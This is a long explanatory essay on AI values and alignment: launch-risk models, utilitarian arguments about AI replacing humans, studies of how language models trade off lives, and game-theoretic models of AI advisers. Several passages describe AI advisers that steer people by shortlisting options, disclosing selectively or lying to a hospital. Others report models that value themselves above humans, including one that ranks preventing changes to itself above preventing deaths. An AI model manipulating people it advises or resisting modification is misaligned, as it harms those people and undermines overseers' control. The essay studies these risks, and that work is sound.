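This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may make AI safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best plan is to wait a little over nine years and launch when the risk is about 19%. After that, the harm from another year of ordinary deaths outweighs the benefit of added safety.

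Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. One of the paper's models represents this caution with a figure from health economics, which makes a lifespan of *T* years worth *T*^0.74 if we ignore the discounting of later years. Someone with that utility function would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39% chance of death for the same prize. When the prize is 1,400 years, the caution makes little difference, lowering the highest acceptable chance of death only from 97% to about 93%. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally makes the best launch date earlier, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose by gambling.

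Bostrom says in a footnote that his analysis could be made more general by replacing the probability that everyone dies with the expected share of the population that dies. An AI that maximised the life-years of existing people would therefore be willing to let nearly 97% of them die for certain if the rest then lived for 1,400 years. The survivors would be human versions of Nozick's utility monsters, because their gains would outweigh everyone else's losses. Most people would surely find this much worse than a gamble in which everyone faces the same risk, so they must care about something besides the sum of life-years. Bostrom doesn't claim otherwise, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

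### Would it matter if AIs replaced us?

These thresholds give extinction a value of zero. But if AIs outlived humanity and flourished, a total utilitarian would count their wellbeing. Call the value of that future *U*, and suppose it is lower than *V*. The threshold becomes

*p* < (*V* − *v*)/(*V* − *U*).

If *U* is at least as large as *v*, the right-hand side is at least 1, and no risk of human extinction is too high.

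AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that this reasoning already influences the people who build AI. The essay argues that total utilitarianism is far more common inside AI companies than outside them, and that its followers might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful machines. For example, they might release an AI that shared their values even after voters had decided to keep humans in charge. The essay also reads Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% as evidence of utilitarian priorities, with humans in "a terrarium".

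The essay is right about what a pure sum implies, but its evidence about people is thin. It relies partly on personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism, and on researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It suggests that the US government might block utilitarian influence inside AI companies, which would be a drastic response to such evidence.

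A committed total utilitarian might answer that the outcome the essay warns about isn't obviously bad. If AIs that don't share our preferences are conscious, satisfying their preferences counts too. They would learn from human writing, so their values might be closer to ours than those of a machine built only to make paperclips. Most humans aren't utilitarians either, and might keep whole planets as nature reserves instead of filling them with happy minds. On this view, it is unclear whether making AI share human preferences would do good overall. But the argument depends on AIs being conscious and on their lives going well, and an AI civilisation could just as easily resemble an automated company pursuing profit for ever. Anyone who cares especially about people now alive, or about humanity's survival, also still has the same reasons to make AI share human preferences.

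*Suicidal Compassion* recommends a different weighting, which Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes for humans and AIs alike. An agent *u* should maximise

Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of being *i* and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is how closely *i* is connected to the agent. If every *c* is 1, this is utilitarianism. If *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, it is egoism. Hendrycks wants something in between and suggests measuring connection by shared information, with the credit for each piece divided among everyone who carries it. Suppose an AI's identity consists of 100 equally large pieces of information, including 20 memories that it shares with one person and nobody else. That person gets half the credit for the 20, so their connectedness is 0.1. Facts that billions of people know add almost nothing.

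An AI like this would have its own reason to protect the people it had a history with, and a crowd of barely happy strangers couldn't outweigh them by numbers alone. But it might not protect humanity as a whole, because the weight it gives others depends on its connections to them, and an AI that had spent its existence working with other AIs might be most closely connected to those AIs.

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, raises other objections in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He argues that because copies share credit, creating a million more copies of someone who is being tortured would hardly count as bad. If everyone were miserable, adding a crowd of slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement, because some of the concern would shift to them. Hendrycks's rough figures, which the paper calls illustrative, imply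 that a person should matter to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. Adelstein also notes that the theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up the principle that it is good to make everyone better off while adding happy people. That principle is close to Arrhenius's dominance addition, so Hendrycks's weights avoid the conclusion in much the same way as averaging does.

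### Could the AI be right?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their values through philosophical reflection, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that hosted Adelstein as a visiting scholar, Adelstein's main worry is that humanity will lock in its present values, which Adelstein thinks would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

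History gives this argument some force, since earlier generations were confident that slavery was acceptable. If people would come to agree with the AI after enough thought, following it might be a loss only by the standards they hold today. But such an AI would be hard to tell apart from one whose values have drifted, because both would reject things that people now believe and could argue well for doing so. Adelstein grants in *Can AI do philosophy?* that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still considers it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AI can do good philosophy. A mistake about whether humanity should continue could not be corrected, which is a reason not to hand that decision over to an AI.

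Human utilitarians rarely act on total welfare alone. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, comes close to that logic in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays about the long-term future. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that if it does, its future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, a plan with a 9% chance of the best feasible future and a 91% chance of extinction beats the present course, which has an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future.

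MacAskill doesn't recommend any such plan. The essays say that nobody has to always maximise the good regardless of the means, that we also have obligations to people alive today, and that abstract arguments shouldn't override common sense when they recommend something harmful. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone unsure which moral theory is true should set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if they think super-beneficiaries would probably use those resources better. Even a utilitarian who is sure of the theory has reason to compromise if they might lose a fight over the future, since the fight could leave everyone with less.

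All of this restraint comes from respect for rights, doubt about the theory, or other people's power to object, not from the calculation of total wellbeing. An AI that maximised total wellbeing, was certain this was right and had nothing to fear from anyone would have none of these reasons for restraint.

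## How do present models trade off lives?

An impartial AI would give the same weight to a life saved in any country, but language models' answers have often suggested that they don't. Mazeika and colleagues reported in February 2025 that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This is an exchange rate over lives, the number of lives in one group that a chooser treats as equal in value to one life in another. The researchers calculated the rate from GPT-4o's answers to many simpler questions rather than asking it to make such a trade, so the rate's meaning depends on their method.

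### From answers to an exchange rate

The researchers start by giving the model forced choices between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in two countries from a terminal illness. They ask which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and tell it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeat each question with the options in both orders, which gives a probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

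They then fit a random-utility model, which assumes that an outcome's utility varies around an average from one answer to the next. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average utilities *μ*ₓ and *μ*ᵧ, and standard deviations *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ, the probability of picking *x* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a number drawn from the standard bell curve falls below *z*. Equal averages give a probability of 50%. If the gap between the averages is as large as the noise (the square root in the formula), the probability is 84%.

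Finally, they fit a curve to the average utilities for each group *X*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *N* is the number of people saved, *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* measures how quickly utility grows with the number saved.

Suppose this gives 0.5 ln *N* for Arcadia and 0.5 ln *N* + 1.15 for Ruritania, two imaginary countries. Saving one Ruritanian has a utility of 1.15. To find how many Arcadians are worth the same, we solve 0.5 ln *N* = 1.15, which gives ln *N* = 2.3 and *N* ≈ 10, so the exchange rate is about ten Arcadians to one Ruritanian.

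If the noise is 1, the model picks one Ruritanian over one Arcadian 87% of the time, and it picks ten Arcadians over one Arcadian just as often. A rate of ten therefore means changing the nationality affects the model's answers as much as multiplying the number of people by ten.

If we halve *a* for both countries, the model's preference for one Ruritanian over one Arcadian stays the same, but the exchange rate rises to about 100. A very high rate can therefore mean either that nationality has a large effect on a model's answers or that the number of people has very little effect.

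A logarithmic curve would also make a model extremely cautious if the model used it to judge lotteries. The model would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a coin toss between saving one and saving 10,000. Even the cautious square-root function from the earlier disaster example would give the coin toss a much higher value.

### What the answers seemed to show

GPT-4o's answers placed lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In a separate comparison of years of healthy life, GPT-4o seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

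They also fitted utilities to 23 models' choices among 500 varied outcomes. The fit was better for larger models, whose choices were also more consistent. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predicted anything beyond forced choices by asking open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and they tried retraining one model to match a simulated citizens' assembly.

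Consistent answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. The experiment did not test how GPT-4o would advise an army or compare charities. In an online discussion of the study, one critic pointed out that readers might still take the ten-to-one figure to mean that the model would tell an army to sacrifice nearly ten Americans to save one Japanese person, or that it would count a life saved in Japan ten times as much when comparing charities.

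### Did the models understand the question?

Another critic reran parts of the experiment with the researchers' code and found signs that the models weren't treating the two options as alternatives. In one question, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, had to choose between saving a Muslim from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It chose the money 68% of the time when the money came second, but almost always chose to save the person when the money came first. When the critic asked it to explain one of the times it chose the money, its answer described the $30 as a tangible benefit and gave no sign that taking it meant letting someone die.

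The critic suspected that the model was choosing the better of two pieces of news. This could produce a gap between countries even if the model valued every life equally. For example, a person's recovery from malaria in Nigeria is good news. The same news from the United States is more ambiguous, because malaria is so rare there that a case could signal an outbreak.

To remove the ambiguity, the critic rewrote the options so that each stated what happened to both groups. The choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, for instance, became a choice between saving the Christians while the Muslims died and saving the Muslims while the Christians died. With similar wording for the $30 question, GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first. In the full experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between religions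 and nationalities, although the rates still weren't exactly one to one.

The critic also doubted that the models were selfish. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life for "you" far more when the prompt said only "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. It may have valued "you" highly because it took the word to mean a person.

The study's first author replied that GPT-4o-mini had chosen to save the person over 95% of the time when given the $30 question again. The critic also reran the same prompt and got quite different probabilities at different times. The author added that sums of money had ranked near the bottom in the original experiment, so confusion about them could hardly explain the gaps between countries. The author also argued that the order of the options might matter because a model with no preference always answers "A", which averages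 out to indifference once the researchers reverse the options.

The author accepted that the study should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. But adding that the people "would otherwise die" or rewording the question in other ways had barely changed the results, as long as the model kept its default persona. The author also defended studying hypothetical choices, arguing that we would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that they would ever attack one.

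These replies make it unlikely that the preferences were just noise, but they don't support the size of the exchange rates. The critic's rewording changed those rates even though, under the study's interpretation of the question, it didn't change who would live or die. The author also conceded that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

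That last result may matter most, because an AI that decides who lives would probably reason first. One participant in a later discussion countered that armies and hospitals might prefer faster models that skip the reasoning. Another replied that reasoning models were already cheap and would soon replace the others in armies and hospitals too.

Not all newer models gave more equal answers. In October 2025, a blogger tested a range of them with a similar method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people's lives at about an eighth of Black people's and an eighteenth of South Asians'. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white people's lives at a twentieth of the others'. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that was roughly even-handed about both race and sex.

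A comparison of immigrants, native-born Americans and immigration officers suggests that wording again had a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although both terms refer to the same people. The model seems to have responded to the connotations of the words, so its answers can't be a stable valuation of the lives they describe.

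### How much does the task matter?

Outside a laboratory, a model usually compares outcomes while doing another task, such as drafting an article. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task changes the comparison. They put the same questions to five models under five conditions: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and no context. The models could reason for a few hundred words before choosing.

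The models made more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments. In one, they compared countries, for example by choosing which has the more interesting culture. In the other, they chose among 50 outcomes, including averting one death in each of seven regions, receiving various sums of money, a nuclear war, and the model's own replacement.

Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. If averting a death had a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million had a utility of 2, the rate would be 1.5. For each pair of outcomes, they divided the highest rate in any of the five contexts by the lowest. The median of these ratios averaged 2.47 across the five models and was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. For human life against large sums of money, the median was 1.89, so changing the context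 alone could nearly double the dollar value placed on a life.

These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's ten to one, which is a ratio of numbers of people. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest also exaggerates the typical change in the rate between any two contexts, which was a factor of about 1.55.

Still, ordinary randomness is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the experiment on countries, changing the context significantly altered the choices of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing how randomly the model picked its words in 5%.

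The broad order of the 50 outcomes was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. No context made nuclear war a desirable outcome. But on average, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and outcomes involving human lives, animals or the model itself moved more than world events.

In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions, even though it was allowed to reason. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts, so a developer who checked only those three would have found no problem. Leaving out the context isn't neutral either, since only the Reddit post produced more unusual rankings than that version.

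Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted to read. A student's essay about AI rights might call for a different answer than a news report would. Either way, if a town relied on the model, its choices could match the residents' when it wrote a news article but not when it drafted a budget.

### Trolley problems

To tell whether a model's ranking diverges from people's, researchers also need people's answers, and a great many people have answered trolley problems. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment based on the same idea, people choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

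In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 19 models with 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine. They asked the questions in 107 languages. Because newer models often refuse to answer, they supplied the opening words of each answer, "it should save". They measured how often the models and people spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower status.

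If *m*ᵢ is the model's proportion on the *i*th of these comparisons and *h*ᵢ is people's, the misalignment score is

√((*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²),

which can range from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 is what a model would get if it differed from people by about 24 percentage points on every comparison. Foster School of Business' *Can You Trust AI with Life and Death Decisions?* quotes Kleiman-Weiner as saying that the least aligned models were more likely than people to spare the young, women, the fit and those of higher status.

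GPT-4o Mini scored worst, mainly because its answers tended to be all or nothing. For example, it always spared humans over pets, whereas people occasionally chose the pets. This points to a weakness in the score. If 80% of people would spare a child over an elderly man, an AI that always spared the child would lose marks, even though it did what most people wanted every time. It could match people perfectly on that comparison by sparing the child at random 80% of the time, but it would then go against the majority in one crash out of five.

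All-or-nothing answers can do harm, though. If 55% of people would spare a woman over a man, a model that always does so turns a slight preference into a rule under which the man always dies. Many of the 45% would object to that rule, and much of the majority might too. Moral Machine respondents judged single cases, and nobody asked them what policy they would want over thousands of crashes, so their answers don't show how many would object.

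The models' answers also depended somewhat on the wording. Jin and colleagues tested two models on five paraphrases in 14 languages, and the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five in about 76% of cases. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found a far larger effect when it replicated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which had concluded that models trained to reason are more utilitarian. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried a version that described the situation, and another that asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

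| | Original | Situation described | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time, so its 14% doesn't show that it was against pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes this to the request for advice, which may trigger the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because replacing only the prompt's opening sentence with a description of the situation also removed the problem.

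GPT-4o-mini's perfect record is no more trustworthy, because the model still answered "yes" after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. The same version, given the same original prompt, answered "yes" 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later.

Reasoning made more of a difference when saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge. GPT-4o almost never said "yes" under any wording. When the prompt described the situation, o3-mini said "yes" 71% of the time and o3 43%. But with the original wording, both refused more than half the time and otherwise usually said "no". GPT-4o-mini said "yes" at most 7% of the time when asked whether to push, but 92% when asked whether pushing was permissible. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

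### Do people want machines to choose as humans would?

Comparisons like these assume that an AI should do what people would do in its place, but people may want something different from a machine. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Each participant read one of four versions, which differed in who made the decision and whether the story mentioned the engineers behind it.

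| Whose decision participants judged | Diverting is permissible | They should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly. They were less willing to sacrifice the single miner when the story mentioned the engineers, even though every robot has someone who built it. The difference was clearest between the robot and the engineers: 78.7% thought the robot should divert the train, while 65.3% thought engineers should program it to. The difference between the repairman and the engineers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

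Chen and Xie suggest that people may expect more of programmers because programmers have time to think. Whatever the reason, humanity's ranking of the options seems to depend partly on whether people picture a machine deciding or its makers deciding in advance. About two thirds or more of each group still favoured diverting the train, so OpenAI's models mostly agreed with the majority when they gave a clear answer about the lever.

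Allocating hospital beds may be a harder case than trolley problems. Chen and Xie cite earlier research in which people were more likely to want fairness put above total benefit when an AI, rather than a human, allocated scarce resources. An AI that saved as many lives as possible could therefore diverge from people's wishes, even if they would approve of a human doctor doing the same.

### From answers to actions

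A model can rank one group's survival above another's in a questionnaire without acting on that ranking. In the writing competitions described earlier, Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly than when it was one they ranked low, although directly asking them to try hard did improve their work. The sponsor's prizes included saving people of a certain nationality or religion, saving animals, and funding a policy. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English.

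The appeal improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the preferred outcomes didn't reliably improve it in any. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to some of its plans. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, their pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons against pieces written without a sponsor. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", raised its win rate to 61.2%. Zhou and Ackerman reasonably conclude that the fitted utilities don't work like desires that drive a model's effort, though they didn't test the most advanced models.

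This is reassuring about an AI that might secretly work harder for one nationality than another, but less so about shared decisions, in which people ask the AI to compare options, much as the questionnaires do. If a town asks which district should get a clinic, a biased ranking does harm however little effort the AI puts into it. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

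Preferences fitted to models' answers can also mispredict their choices in a different setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such preferences to predict how models would play the final round of several games, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own earnings. The size of the errors about a partner's earnings or damage to the environment varied by game and model.

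None of these experiments involved real patients, and GPT-4o's ten-to-one ratio doesn't predict what a model would do if real lives were at stake. But a patient's nationality might still affect a model's decision. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models decided which patients to treat first. The models' decisions varied with the patients' nationality, religion and body type even when the medical cases were identical.

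The study simulates a disaster in which patients arrive over time and several AI agents decide who gets a scarce hospital bed. Every patient has a counterpart with the same condition and story who differs in one demographic attribute, so only that attribute can explain a difference in their treatment. Although this is a simulation, it tests the decision a hospital would actually delegate, and researchers can use it to detect unequal treatment without first inferring a utility function.

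## What happens when the AI advises and people decide?

Keeping the final choice protects people less than it seems to, because an adviser can affect which options they see and what they believe about each one. For example, if an AI shortlists two transport projects for a town, the residents can pick the one they prefer, but they choose only between those two.

| | Residents' utility | AI's utility |
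|---|---|---|
| Tram | 10 | 2 |
| Bus lanes | 8 | 3 |
| Ring road | 6 | 9 |
| Car park | 3 | 10 |

The residents would choose the tram if they saw all four options. The AI does best by listing only the ring road and the car park. The residents then pick the ring road and lose 10 − 6 = 4. If the AI had decided alone, it would have built the car park, and they would have lost 7.

The final say lets the residents avoid their least favourite project, but here it guarantees nothing more. People who choose perfectly from a shortlist of *k* options can always avoid the *k* − 1 worst options overall. If an AI shortlists three options out of a hundred, people could still end up with the 98th best.

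### Telling people only what suits the adviser

The residents could insist on seeing every option, but they would often still need the AI to tell them how good each one was. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and wants a person to answer "yes" as often as possible. The person wants to answer correctly, and knows how common each answer is and how the AI decides what to tell them.

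For example, an AI whose goal is to get the town to repair as many bridges as possible might inspect 100 bridges, 30 of which need repairs. Without advice, the town would repair none and make the right decision on 70 of them. The AI recommends repairing all 30 bad bridges and 30 of the sound ones. Each recommended bridge then has a 50% chance of needing repairs, which is just enough for the town to follow the advice. The town repairs 60 bridges, which is the right decision for 30 of them, and correctly leaves the other 40 alone. It still makes 70 right decisions, but the AI has obtained 60 repairs instead of none.

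Yachbes and Tardos prove that the person gains nothing from such an adviser when the answers are independent. If the answers are related, the person may learn something useful, but the advice closes at most half the gap between the person's unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy, so the town could be right about at most 85 bridges.

The town is at least no worse off than without advice, because it knows how the AI chooses its recommendations. If the town trusted the AI blindly, the AI could recommend repairing all 100 bridges, and the town would be right about only 30.

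### When different mistakes help

Song and colleagues reach a more hopeful result about shortlists, partly because the algorithm in their model isn't designed to steer anyone. It shows the person the top few options in its own ranking. The person has a true ranking but sometimes misjudges which option is better. The algorithm is "aligned" if its ranking matches the person's true ranking.

In their example, a driver values only the best of three routes but mistakes the second-best route for the best 10% of the time. An aligned app shows the best two routes, so the driver still picks the wrong one 10% of the time. A misaligned app that shows the best and worst routes does better, because the driver never confuses those two.

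This can fail if the driver is less accurate and the second-best route is also good. Suppose the routes are worth 10, 8 and 0. A careful driver makes only the mistake just described. A tired driver confuses the best route with the second-best 40% of the time and with the worst 20% of the time.

| Routes shown | Careful driver | Tired driver |
|---|---|---|
| Best and second-best | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| Best and worst | 10 | 8 |

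The tired driver makes fewer mistakes with the second list, but loses 10 instead of 2 on each one. If the second-best route were also worthless, the tired driver would be better off with the second list too, getting 8 instead of 6.

Song and colleagues prove that swapping two of the person's least valued options in the algorithm's ranking always helps, and that moving the person's favourite below a worse option always hurts. For someone who values only one option, the ideal algorithm ranks that option first and the others from worst to best. In less extreme cases, a swap tends to help if another option is far more valuable than both swapped options and the person is fairly accurate. It tends to hurt if the person is very inaccurate or if both swapped options are near the top.

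This result is a reason not to build shortlists by copying people's rankings, but it isn't a reason to want an AI with different aims. An app designed to give the careful driver the best possible journey would also show the best and worst routes if it accounted for the driver's mistakes. An app that earned money from the second-best route could use the same method against the driver by listing that route beside the worst one.

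### How far to trust an AI that might be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask in *Friend or Foe* how much influence to give an AI that may be perfectly aligned or trying to do harm. In their main example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, but the hospital doesn't know which ones. Treating a patient who benefits scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and not treating a patient scores 0. Without further information, the hospital treats nobody.

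The hospital gives the AI one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The AI reports how many in each group would benefit, and the hospital acts on the report. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, and the AI reports this. The average score is then 0.4.

A hostile AI could say instead that nobody in the smaller group would benefit but two thirds of the larger group would. This claim agrees with the hospital's records, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The hospital then treats the larger group, nobody benefits, and the average score is −0.6.

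Fudenberg and Liang advise a cautious hospital to give the AI only facts that single out rare groups. Suppose the hospital's records show that 25% of patients would benefit from a treatment, and the AI can distinguish only 1% of patients from the other 99%. To persuade the hospital to treat the 99%, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them would benefit, which the records rule out. The AI can therefore cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients.

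This caution has a price. When fewer than a third of patients would benefit, letting the AI influence a share *q* of them can raise the average score by at most *q* or lower it by at most *q*. If *α* is the probability that the AI is hostile, and we count only these two extremes, the expected score is

(1 − *α*)*q* − *αq* = (1 − 2*α*)*q*.

A hospital that maximises its expected score should therefore rely fully on the AI if it is more likely to be aligned than hostile, and otherwise ignore it. Suppose 30% of patients would benefit and the AI has a 20% chance of being hostile. Full reliance has an expected score of 0.18. Limiting the AI's influence to 10% of patients improves the worst case from −0.3 to −0.1 but cuts the expected score by two thirds, to 0.06.

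If between a third and two thirds of patients would benefit, a hostile AI has more ways to mislead, and a compromise can be the best choice. These are the figures when 40% would benefit:

| Largest share the AI can single out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of hostility is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
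| None | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The hospital can risk less relative to what it might gain if it knows that a fact might prove a patient needs treatment but could never prove the opposite. Suppose 30% of patients would benefit, and no fact available to the AI could lower any patient's chance of benefiting below 20%. The AI can then single out 12.5% of patients. The best case is a gain of 0.125, but the worst is a loss of only 0.075, because a fifth of the wrongly chosen patients would benefit anyway.

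All of these limits depend on records that the AI can't contradict without being caught. A hospital may have such records for an established treatment, but a town considering the first project of its kind won't. The model also leaves out AIs that are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly hostile. An AI that only overvalued hospital wings would usually do less damage than these worst cases.

### Can rival advisers keep each other honest?

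A person who consults several AIs may not need any of them to be aligned. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this for a person whose utility function *u* is close to a weighted average of the AIs' functions, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one, and for every action and situation,

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*,

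where *c* is any constant. In geometric terms, the person's function must lie in or near the convex hull of the AIs' functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Each AI's developer first fixes how its model will respond, and the person then consults the models and acts. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer could do better by changing only its own model. Collina and colleagues show that if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the person to their best action, then in every such equilibrium the person does at most 2*ε* worse than they would with that AI.

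One of their examples is a doctor who takes advice from AIs made by rival drug companies. Suppose drug A is better for 60% of patients and drug B for the rest, but only the AIs can tell which drug is better for a given patient. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each AI values patients' outcomes as the doctor does, but it also gains 8 when the doctor prescribes its company's drug and loses 8 when the doctor prescribes the rival's.

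| | Doctor | A's AI | B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful advice, so everyone gets A | 7.6 | 15.6 | −0.4 |
| Each patient gets the right drug | 10 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

A's AI does better if the doctor stays ignorant, but B's AI gains 8.8 by revealing who needs which drug. The two biases cancel, so the doctor's utility is exactly the average of the AIs' utilities. If the doctor could do better, the average would rise too, so at least one AI would gain by telling the truth. The general proof works the same way, with an error of up to *ε* at each of the two outcomes, as in the earlier 2*e* limit.

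Now suppose both AIs favour drug A. Each gets 15.6 if they say nothing useful and 11.6 if the doctor learns the truth. Neither has any reason to speak up, and the doctor is stuck at 7.6. Adding a hundred more AIs with the same bias wouldn't help, since every weighted average of identical functions is the same function. (If both AIs happened to be honest, neither could hide the truth by changing its own advice, so honesty would also be an equilibrium. But nothing guarantees it, and both prefer silence.)

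Competition between models helps only if they err in different directions. They could realistically share a bias, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities.

The AIs must also respond to one another. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. One AI wants convictions and the other wants acquittals, and the judge's utility is the sum of theirs. If each AI acts as though it were the only adviser, the first reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway. The second reveals just enough for the judge to acquit all of the innocent and half of the guilty. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as by convicting everyone, but would get 2 with full information.

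Collina and colleagues tested how easily a combination of AIs can match a person. They gave a language model 100 variants of a prompt and asked it to judge 1,000 moral scenarios or rate films. The best non-negative combination of variants had a lower average squared error than the best single variant, by about 52% for the moral judgements and 75% for the films. But the moral judgements to be matched came from another language model, not a person. The theorem also requires a small error for every action and situation, not just a low average.

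They also simulated competition among up to six advisers, and the person always did at least as well as the theorem predicted. In most cases, adding a second adviser brought a significant improvement. These were small games with known utilities, so they provide little evidence about whether real companies would behave this way.

### How well must people reason?

The competition result makes the strongest assumptions about people. The doctor must know how each AI would respond in any situation and draw the correct conclusions from what it says. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and they prove two versions with weaker assumptions. In one, the person reports their beliefs honestly and usually picks the better action. They still do nearly as well as they would with full information, if the conversation is long enough and their knowledge overlaps suitably with the AIs'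 knowledge.

In the other version, the person tries all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves them best. This is closer to how people choose products, but they must be able to tell which AI has served them well. A driver can compare journey times within a week, whereas a town may need decades to find out whether new water pipes were a good investment. If people can't recognise better advice, an AI gains little by offering it.

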